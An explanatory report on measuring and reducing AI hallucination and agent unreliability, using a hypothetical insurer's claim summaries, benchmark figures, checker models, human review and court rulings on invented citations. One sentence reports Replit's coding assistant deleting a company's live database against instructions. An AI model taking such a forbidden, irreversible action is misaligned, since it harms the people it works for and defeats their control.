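For a given 50% length, falling risk means an agent succeeds more often on very long tasks than it would under constant risk, but less often on short ones. The task length at which this agent succeeds 99% of the time would be about seven minutes under constant risk and about 25 seconds under falling risk. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer than his. Ord concludes that lengths at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". High-stakes users need those lengths and can't get them by extrapolating from a 50% length.

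Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves don't even establish that risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50% risk. The agent will complete about 75% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were the same for every task, it would complete about 31% of four-hour tasks, but it actually completes 51%, because nearly all the easy ones succeed. The agent looks as if it becomes safer as it goes along, though the risk never changes within any task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

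Zhao then tested whether a step is as hard in a long task as in a short one, using chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. In a pilot, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B got all the steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573 of 800. The same effect appeared in three further experiments. It was largest in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose success on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the task had 96 steps.

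Most of the drop on the first model, and about half on the second, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the result is a reason not to measure *r* on short tasks and raise it to a large power, since the same steps may fail more often inside a longer job.

Splitting a long task into checked stages may reduce errors. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate returned to that of a short task. The insurer could similarly split a claim into stages, as long as a person or an automated check confirms the figures passed from one stage to the next.

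### Agents that recover from mistakes

The case against this arithmetic is that agents plainly do much better than it suggests. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 500 actions and an agent finishes half of them, its rate of lasting errors is at most about 0.14% per action. Agents surely type the wrong command more often than that, but they run the program, see it fail and fix the mistake. If the length of task that agents finish half the time has gone from 59 minutes to eight hours, the rate of lasting errors per minute has dropped about eightfold.

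In experiments, too, agents recover well from some kinds of trouble. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with 20% probability, using faults such as timeouts and malformed responses. Most of the 15 models tested performed nearly as well as they did without these faults. Mathematics has more striking examples, such as the AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. A formal proof can run to thousands of steps, but a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the model can keep trying until it finds a valid one.

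This is a good objection to using *r*^*k* with the raw error rate. It is weaker as a defence of agents that work from documents, because the recoveries it cites depend on a signal of error. A tool that times out returns an error message, but an unsupported sentence in a claim summary doesn't. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches only 20% of its errors instead of 90%, it reaches even odds of an uncorrected error at about step 86, not 693. An insurer can therefore learn little from an agent's record on day-long programming tasks about how it will do on day-long reading tasks, where fewer mistakes produce a signal.

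Repair can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent rechecks every step, fixes 90% of its errors and spoils one correct step in 1,000. The rate of lasting errors is then double what it would be if rechecking spoiled nothing, and the chance of at least one lasting error reaches 50% at about step 350. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite an instruction not to.

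They mainly found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They ran models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 five times on each task. One set of tasks consisted of general research questions, and the other of customer-service requests to an airline. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research questions. Newer models broke the rules much less often in the airline tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would also worry an insurer.

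This is compatible with the progress on long tasks, because the score deliberately ignores how many tasks an agent gets right. Its consistency measure is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. A model that moves from constant failure to four successes in five therefore becomes far more useful but less consistent. Only 26 of the airline tasks had error-free answer keys, so the trend there is based on a small sample.

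### Answering correctly every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures consistency on questions that should be easy for models. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all the variants correctly on every repeated attempt.

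The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by the same company's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Cheaper models fell much further. Each of 12 models from three companies solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but the lowest score for solving them every time was 18.6%. An insurer that tries a cheap model on a few files and sees it succeed could easily miss this inconsistency.

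These scores understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam also has no long documents, so it doesn't test grounding. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These image errors matter for motor claims, which usually include photographs of the damage and often a sketch of the junction.

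### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the insurer tests a model on *n* files and finds no material errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

*q* = 3/*n*.

If a test of *n* summaries finds no errors, the error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer needs about 3,000 summaries with no errors, or about 4,700 if one contains an error. A perfect run on all 1,719 prompts of FACTS Grounding would show only that the failure rate on prompts like those is below 0.17%. At 10,000 files a month, that rate would still allow 17 bad summaries a month.

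No model could have such a run under the current judges, because they would fail about 22% of flawless answers. A judge can also be too lenient. If it misses half of the errors, a clean run of *n* answers shows only that the true error rate is below about 6/*n*. The reviewers in such a test therefore have to be very good at finding errors, or the insurer has to allow for the ones they miss.

The rule also assumes that each trial is a new, random draw from the work the model will do, so running 30 files 100 times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials. Results from 3,000 clean summaries also don't establish the error rate of the model's next version, which may be a few months away. Testing agents this way soon becomes prohibitively expensive, because each trial is a whole task. If the tasks each take a day, establishing a rate of 0.1% would require 3,000 of them, each checked by an expert. Aviation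 has a more extreme version of the same difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues give the US regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate by testing alone. Designers of such systems need other evidence, such as independent backups and limits on what a failing part can do.

### Errors that every copy shares

If the insurer's 500 monthly errors were independent, the total would stay between about 450 and 550 in nearly every month. But the errors could all come from one misreading, such as the model applying the policy's exclusion for river flooding to burst pipes as well. If burst pipes make up 5% of claims in an ordinary month, the insurer would still have 500 errors, but all of them would be wrongly refused claims from customers with burst pipes. In a month of hard frost, burst pipes might make up 40% of claims,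 and the model would get 4,000 wrong.

The model might have passed a test without a mistake and still had this problem. If the insurer drew its 3,000 test files from August, when perhaps one claim in 5,000 involves a burst pipe, the sample could easily have contained none. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so they all tend to read the clause the same way. Twenty clerks would also make mistakes, but they would be unlikely to share this one, and a colleague would probably say something to a clerk who refused dozens of burst-pipe claims.

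Repeated runs of an agent on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another analysis Zhao cites found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length for one run. It would have been four times shorter if the risk of failure had been constant and equal for all tasks. These figures show that copies of an agent have trouble with the same tasks, but two copies can fail a task through different mistakes.

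Clustering also limits what the insurer gains from running a second copy of the model and looking for disagreements. If the two copies erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.25% of files, or 25 a month. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on about 260 files a month, and if they shared every error, both would be wrong on all 500. When several insurers use the same model, a shared misreading can affect all their customers at once, and an insurer will see nothing unusual when it compares its refusal rate with its competitors'.

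However, shared errors are easier to correct. Once one customer successfully challenges a refusal over a burst pipe, the insurer can search its records for all similar claims and reopen them. To find 500 unrelated mistakes, it would have to reread the files.

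## How much checking and abstaining reduce errors

The insurer with 500 bad summaries a month doesn't have to act on all of them. A second model can check each summary against the claim file, the first model can abstain when its confidence is low, and people can reread whatever looks doubtful. These methods all stop some errors, but they also block good summaries or take up staff time, and these drawbacks grow quickly as the insurer tries to remove more errors.

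### Checking each claim against the source

A checker usually starts by splitting the answer into claims and rewriting each one to make sense on its own. For example, "It lasts two months" becomes "the notice period lasts two months". The checker then finds the passages most likely to be relevant to the claim and estimates the probability that they support it. If the probability is below a threshold, the system can delete the claim, have the model that wrote the answer rewrite it, or send the answer to a person.

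A general model such as GPT-5 can do this with suitable instructions, as it does for FACTS Grounding. Specialised classifiers such as Vectara's HHEM and MiniCheck are much smaller, so running them on every answer is affordable. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a classifier that marks unsupported words directly, without splitting the answer first. On RAGTruth, it had an F1 score of 79% for deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that contained one with the share of answers containing one that the classifier flagged. The test used RAGTruth's original labels, which omit hundreds of errors, so the classifier's real performance is uncertain.

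False alarms add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about a third of fully supported 20-claim answers.

By the earlier estimate from Google's validation data, GPT-5, one of the FACTS judges, caught 67.6% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 27.4% of grounded ones. If it does equally well on 10,000 of the insurer's summaries, of which 500 contain a material error, it will flag about 338 bad summaries and 2,600 good ones. About 7,060 summaries will pass, and about 162 of those (2.3%) will contain a material error, compared with 5% before checking.

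| Checker | Bad summaries flagged | Good summaries flagged | Bad summaries passed | Error rate among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, version 2 instructions | 338 | 2,600 | 162 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, version 2 instructions | 243 | 1,580 | 257 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5, version 1 instructions | 140 | 680 | 360 | 3.9% |

(Calculated from the validation results of Cheng and colleagues.)

A checker that flags more answers doesn't always catch more ungrounded ones. In the same validation by Cheng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both with version 1's instructions, each passed 49 of the 68 ungrounded answers, but Claude wrongly flagged three times as many grounded answers as GPT-5 did.

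As a checker, GPT-5 with the newer instructions cuts any low error rate by slightly more than half. If checkers of this quality made independent mistakes, it would take five of them to get from 5% to 0.1%, and together they would block about 80% of the good summaries.

A checker is more useful for choosing which summaries people should reread. About one in nine of the flagged summaries is bad, compared with one in 20 overall. If staff reread all 2,940 flagged summaries and recognise three-quarters of the bad ones, they will correct about 254 and leave about 246 in circulation. If they reread the same number chosen at random, they would correct only about 110.

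These estimates assume that the checker finds the insurer's errors as easily as it found those in Google's validation set. This assumption is least likely to hold when the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the summaries. Self-preference has only a small effect, but the checker may also share the writing model's misreadings, which could let through many more errors. Suppose 200 of the 500 bad summaries come from a policy clause that both models misread. The checker passes all 200, along with about 97 of the other 300, and the error rate among the summaries it passes is 4.1%. The insurer is then blocking more than a quarter of its good summaries for very little reduction in the error rate.

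Using models from different companies should help. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, uses judges from three companies for some of its benchmarks. But such models train on much of the same text and may still misread the same clause. The insurer can test for this by planting known errors in summaries, including errors its own model has made before, and counting how many the checker finds.

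Even a perfect checker of this kind would miss omissions, and errors that come from retrieving the wrong policy.

### What a model gives up by declining

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, but it then answers fewer questions. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined on FACTS Search, the part of the FACTS suite that tests models with a search engine.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
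|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 66.2% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 71.4% |

(From Cheng and colleagues. The share of wrong answers is the remainder.)

Over 1,000 questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would make 38 fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro but give 140 fewer right answers. Claude is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It is easy to imagine errors doing that much harm in medicine or law, but not in trivia quizzes.

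Declining sometimes doesn't seem to reduce the number of right answers. GPT-5 mini got slightly more questions right than o4-mini and made about a third as many errors. It must have declined mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong, or been better at searching, so the comparison isn't a clean test of abstention. On the memory questions of FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the time and o3 1.9%. GPT-5's share of right answers was 1.3 points lower than o3's, and its share of wrong answers was about ten points lower. Nearly anyone would accept that tradeoff, but a ranking by accuracy puts o3 ahead.

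Company announcements can combine wrong answers and declined questions into a single error rate. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 3 Pro reduced the error rate on FACTS Search by 55% compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that figure counts declined questions as errors. Wrong answers alone still fell by about half, from 23.5% to 11.8%.

### What "hallucination rate" means on AA-Omniscience

The lowest hallucination rates in the news in late 2026 come from a benchmark of short questions answered from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no documents or search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A judge model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

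The benchmark's hallucination rate is

(incorrect answers) / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it measures bluffing. A separate score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, uses the same definition on a harder set of 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67).

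Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon's figure to one more decimal place and describes it as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. The model is wrong less often than that, because the 4.2% is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Voss also reports that it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers make up at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. Carbon's net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the leaderboard, so it can't have got more than about 66% right, which means it answered at least 1.4% of all questions wrongly.

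| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 45% to 66% | 1.4% to 2.3% | 33% to 53% | 4% |

(Calculated from published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores. The first two models took the original test and the others took version 1.1.)

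Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates at launch, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable's hallucination rate is more than ten times Carbon's, but Fable answers many more questions correctly. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but Carbon is better if the harm is at least four times the good, even if Carbon's accuracy is only 45%.

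The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. After someone on social media asked whether Gemini 3 Flash was fit for anything serious, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that the model's 91% hallucination rate was not a share of all its answers. By contrast, a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that it would also have had an Omniscience Index of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested.

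Google's models now decline to answer far more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate at 88% in late 2025, and its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points with the next release. Even allowing for the changed questions, a fall to 4% in about a year is remarkable. But the reasoning setting matters. Carbon at high reasoning ranked first on the benchmark in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that it hallucinated more than Argon at launch.

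None of this shows how well the same models abstain when they write from documents. A model has to decide only once whether to answer a short question, but in a long summary it has to decide whether to include each claim. Fan and colleagues found that models declined far less often in long conversations than on short questions.

### Deleting doubtful claims, with a guarantee

A system can abstain from part of a long answer by leaving out the claims that are most likely to be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to choose which claims to delete so that a known share of the answers will contain no errors.

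People first label every claim in the model's answers to a set of typical prompts as right or wrong. The method also gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by having the model answer the prompt several more times and counting how often the claim reappears. For each answer, it then finds the lowest cut-off score that would delete every wrong claim. This cut-off is high when a wrong claim has a high score, and an answer without errors needs none.

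With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the method sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. It then deletes every claim that scores below that cut-off from each new answer. If new prompts come from the same population as the labelled ones, the cut-off that a new answer needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the others. There is a 90% chance that it falls in one of the lowest 90, in which case the deletions remove every error. In general, for *n* labelled answers and a tolerated failure rate α, the method takes the cut-off in position

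(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The proof holds for any model and for confidence scores of any quality, but a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 labelled answers. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe choice is to delete everything. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled answers. With 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, an unlucky set could easily leave the true rate at 85%.

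The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are bad, but the method then has to delete more claims. If each answer in a batch had 20 claims, one of them wrong, and the scores were no better than random, the method would have to delete 18 claims per answer to remove the error from 90% of the answers. With good scores, deleting two or three might be enough. Mohri and Hashimoto report that, in tests on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics, they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original output.

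Those levels are too low for the insurer, since 95% of its summaries are already free of material errors. Filtering to a 90% target would probably remove almost nothing. Reaching 99% would mean filtering out confidently stated errors, which takes a much higher cut-off and removes many more true claims.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, object that the original guarantee is only an average over all topics. If 80% of the insurer's files are simple and 98% of those summaries are clean, the overall rate reaches 90% even when only 58% of the summaries of complicated files are clean. They developed a version whose guaranteed level can vary with the kind of prompt, and improved the scoring so that the method deletes fewer true claims.

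The average also depends on the mix of files. If complicated files rise from 20% to 60% of the total after a storm, the share of clean summaries falls from 90% to 74%, and the insurer can't tell from the system's output. It would have to keep labelling a sample of recent summaries to notice the drop. It would also need a new cut-off whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

Deleting claims can mislead the reader even when every remaining claim is correct. For example, a filter might keep a lease's two-month notice period but delete the rule that the notice can't expire in the first year. The answer would still satisfy the guarantee but give the tenant bad advice.

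### Whether people catch the errors

Most plans for high-stakes use rely on a person to catch errors the software misses. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in *Catch Me if You Search*, a study of 560 Americans recruited online. Each participant read nine answers to general questions and rated each one's accuracy from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three contained a major one.

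One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The correct answer was that it passes through the body. The version with a minor hallucination added that swallowed gum can often block the intestines. In the version with a major hallucination, the gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. Some participants saw only the answer, others also saw the top three Google results, and a third group had to run a search themselves.

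| What participants had | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| The answer and three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| The answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

(Average accuracy ratings from Nahar and colleagues, where 5 means completely accurate.)

Search results helped participants tell correct answers from minor hallucinations, roughly doubling the gap between their ratings of the two. But participants still rated the minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten of the search results included a correct answer. Most professional errors look more like the claim about blocked intestines than the one about laughter.

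Nahar and colleagues suggest that fields such as healthcare and law might require users to run their own searches, but their data only partly support this. People who searched for themselves recognised correct answers better and felt more confident, but they were no better at spotting hallucinations than people who were given the results. Participants who enjoy analytical thinking were also more confident in their ratings throughout but did better only on the major hallucinations, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has checked well.

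The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show what share of errors a reviewer would miss. The participants also earned only $3 each and had nothing at stake. A claims handler with the file open should do better, at least early in the day.

Companies may have a reason not to help users check answers. Participants who saw search results rated the model itself lower (3.3 against 3.55 out of 5), presumably because they noticed more of its mistakes.

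People can also rely too much on a tool meant to help them check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 crowdworkers judged factual claims with a search engine or with a model's explanation. Those given explanations were faster than those using search and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. Having the model argue both sides reduced this over-reliance but worked no better than search alone. Giving people both the explanation and the search results was also no better than search alone, so a second safeguard may add nothing.

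Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% of the time they sent the faulty draft unedited. The study is small, but it is closer to real use than a rating task because it counts the errors that would have reached the patient.

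Reviewers may become less careful as models improve and errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a claim summary is a different task, but if the effect carries over, sending reviewers a set in which one summary in nine is bad should keep them more alert than sending them every summary.

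Checking is also slow. The two postgraduates who checked research answers for HalluHard spent about five minutes on each claim. At that pace, a 20-claim summary takes 100 minutes, and the 2,940 flagged summaries would occupy about 30 full-time staff. If the 254 errors they correct would have cost £200 each, the insurer can afford about £17 per review, which is less than the cost of 100 minutes at the UK minimum wage. A handler who already has the file open would be much faster than someone searching for papers, so the insurer should time its own reviewers before deciding. Linking each claim to the exact passage would probably save the most time, provided reviewers read the passages.

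### Combinations tested from start to finish

The calculation for the insurer combines a judge's error rates from one study with a guess about the insurer's reviewers, and it assumes the two are independent, which they may not be. Reviewers who know that a checker has passed a summary may read it less carefully, and the errors the checker misses are probably also the hardest for people to see.

A few studies have measured such combinations directly. In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had models withhold inconsistent answers and counted both the errors avoided and the right answers lost. Si and colleagues tested people working with search, with explanations and with both. Biro and colleagues evaluated a model's drafts after doctors had edited them, but without an automated checker. Magesh and colleagues' tests of legal research products cover whatever retrieval and checking the vendors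 had built in, but not a lawyer's review of the answers.

Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, is one of the current benchmarks closest to professional work. Agents produce legal documents for 120 private tasks, and judges compare each document with the task's source files. A single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. This rule is sensible for high-stakes use, and unlike FACTS Grounding, it doesn't penalize harmless additions. The judges don't send documents back to be fixed, so the benchmark measures how agents perform without outside correction.

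The most informative test for the insurer would be to plant known errors in a few hundred real summaries and run them through its checker and its usual reviewers, without warning the reviewers. It could then count how many errors reach the payment stage, how many good summaries get held up, and how long the work takes.

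## How courts, regulators and deployers treat the remaining errors

Someone has to decide whether the number of errors that get past the insurer's checks is acceptable. Courts and regulators have mostly avoided setting an acceptable number. American judges hold the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for every citation in it. A German court has held Google responsible for false statements in two AI answers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to choose an accuracy level and publish it. Utah is letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments under supervision that decreases as the system treats more patients.

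### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the longest public record of these errors, because opponents and judges look up the citations. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

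Case numbers seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which is on pace to reach about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Part of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures imply about 1,406 cases up to the end of March. However, the database held only 1,455 on 17 May, halfway through a quarter for which it now has 435. Charlotin therefore probably added many cases well after they occurred, and this autumn's count is likely to rise in the same way.

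The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a February 2026 order from a federal appeals court in New Orleans, Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem was getting worse and now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations. A judge can spot an invented case in seconds, because a search finds nothing, but has to read a real case to find out that a quotation isn't in it. If models have moved from inventing cases to misquoting or misstating real ones, the database would shrink even if the number of errors stayed the same.

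The database is good evidence that unchecked errors reach judges, but nobody can calculate an error rate from its total because the number of filings written with AI is unknown.

### A brief drafted with a legal AI product

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), mentioned earlier, concerned a brief drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing the increase in his sentence for having led others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. The lawyer then worked on it for six hours and filed it.

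The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations in the brief that didn't appear in the cited sources. The brief also misstated two earlier decisions. It described one court as reversing a sentence increase on similar facts, when that court had upheld the increase. The other court did throw out an increase, but over how to count participants, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal.

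All of these sources were real, but the judges held that this did not excuse the lawyer. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client, Farris, who had no way of catching the error, has to wait while a new lawyer writes new briefs.

Models with web search often made the same kind of error in HalluHard. Software that checked only whether each case exists would have passed the whole brief. The judges also cited Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools to warn that lawyers can't assume a product is accurate just because a trusted legal publisher sells it.

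### What lawyers have to verify

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, requires lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists and supports the point, and that the quotations are accurate. HalluHard's two verdicts are based on much the same checks.

Judges have mostly derived this duty from rules that predate language models. The New Orleans court considered requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after public comment, in which many people argued that lawyers already had to submit accurate information. At least one state, however, has adopted a new court rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the rule, which requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and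 are accurately cited".

Penalties vary widely. The lawyer in *Fletcher*, whom the judges also found evasive about her use of AI, had to pay $2,500. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor received only a public reprimand because his career had already suffered. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes two Tennessee lawyers who filed briefs with more than 24 fake citations. The law firm Dinsmore & Shohl puts the sanctions in that case at over $100,000.

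These judges punish lawyers for failing to check citations, and none of them asked how often the software is wrong. A lawyer whose tool errs once in 1,000 citations therefore has the same duty to check as before.

### The Munich ruling on AI search answers

People sometimes rely on AI answers they didn't ask for. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during a web search. Under the American rule, the prosecutor would be responsible. A Munich ruling holds the company that generated the answer responsible, at least when the answer harms someone else.

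In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam" produced an AI overview, the summary that Google places above its ordinary results. According to the overview, the publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscription traps. The overview also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. The publisher complained on 2 February. Google referred it to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information.

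On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court, granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction. The court held Google directly liable because an overview is Google's own content, not a list of other people's pages. Google therefore couldn't use the legal protections that cover hosting services and search engines. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned claims.

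Much of the court's reasoning is about grounding, though the court doesn't use the word. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies named in the overview, so the claim came only from Google. The court thought Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with the pages it drew on, which is the comparison a judge model makes in FACTS Grounding.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become harmless because a reader could disprove it with more research. It added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if people had to check every link. This is a strong point against any product that is advertised as saving time but relies on its users to check everything.

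The publisher never used the product, so even a careful user could not have protected the publisher. A low error rate probably wouldn't have helped Google either. A spokesperson defended the overviews by saying that the "overwhelming majority" are accurate, as Security Management reports, but the publisher complained about two particular answers.

The ruling is an injunction against repeating certain statements and awards no damages. The court rejected part of the application, and Google has said it will appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling on the same subject from days later, and SKW Schwarz, a law firm, writes that the two German decisions it compares take different approaches. It is too early to say that European law treats every AI answer as its provider's own statement.

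### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Courts act after an error has done harm, whereas the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to regulate systems before anyone sells them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

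The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Article 9 requires developers to test their systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose, and Article 15 has the European Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks. The omission is reasonable, because one number could hardly suit both a system that screens job applicants and one that assists a judge. But it leaves developers free to pick a flattering measure, such as the share of individual claims that are correct. A hospital or court that buys such a system should ask how many answers contain at least one material error.

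These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). In the 2024 Act, those products included medical devices.

Many of the uses in earlier sections are not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law and AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not a solicitor's research tool or a tool for settling burst-pipe claims. An EU insurer whose system produces 500 bad summaries a month could therefore comply fully with the Act without measuring them under Article 15.

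### Guidance on AI-written clinical notes

Doctors already use software to write up consultations. NHS England's 2025 guidance on these products, which it calls ambient scribes, sets no maximum error rate but makes clinicians responsible for reviewing each note and correcting it where necessary. The guidance treats products that summarise the conversation as probably medical devices, but not products that only transcribe it.

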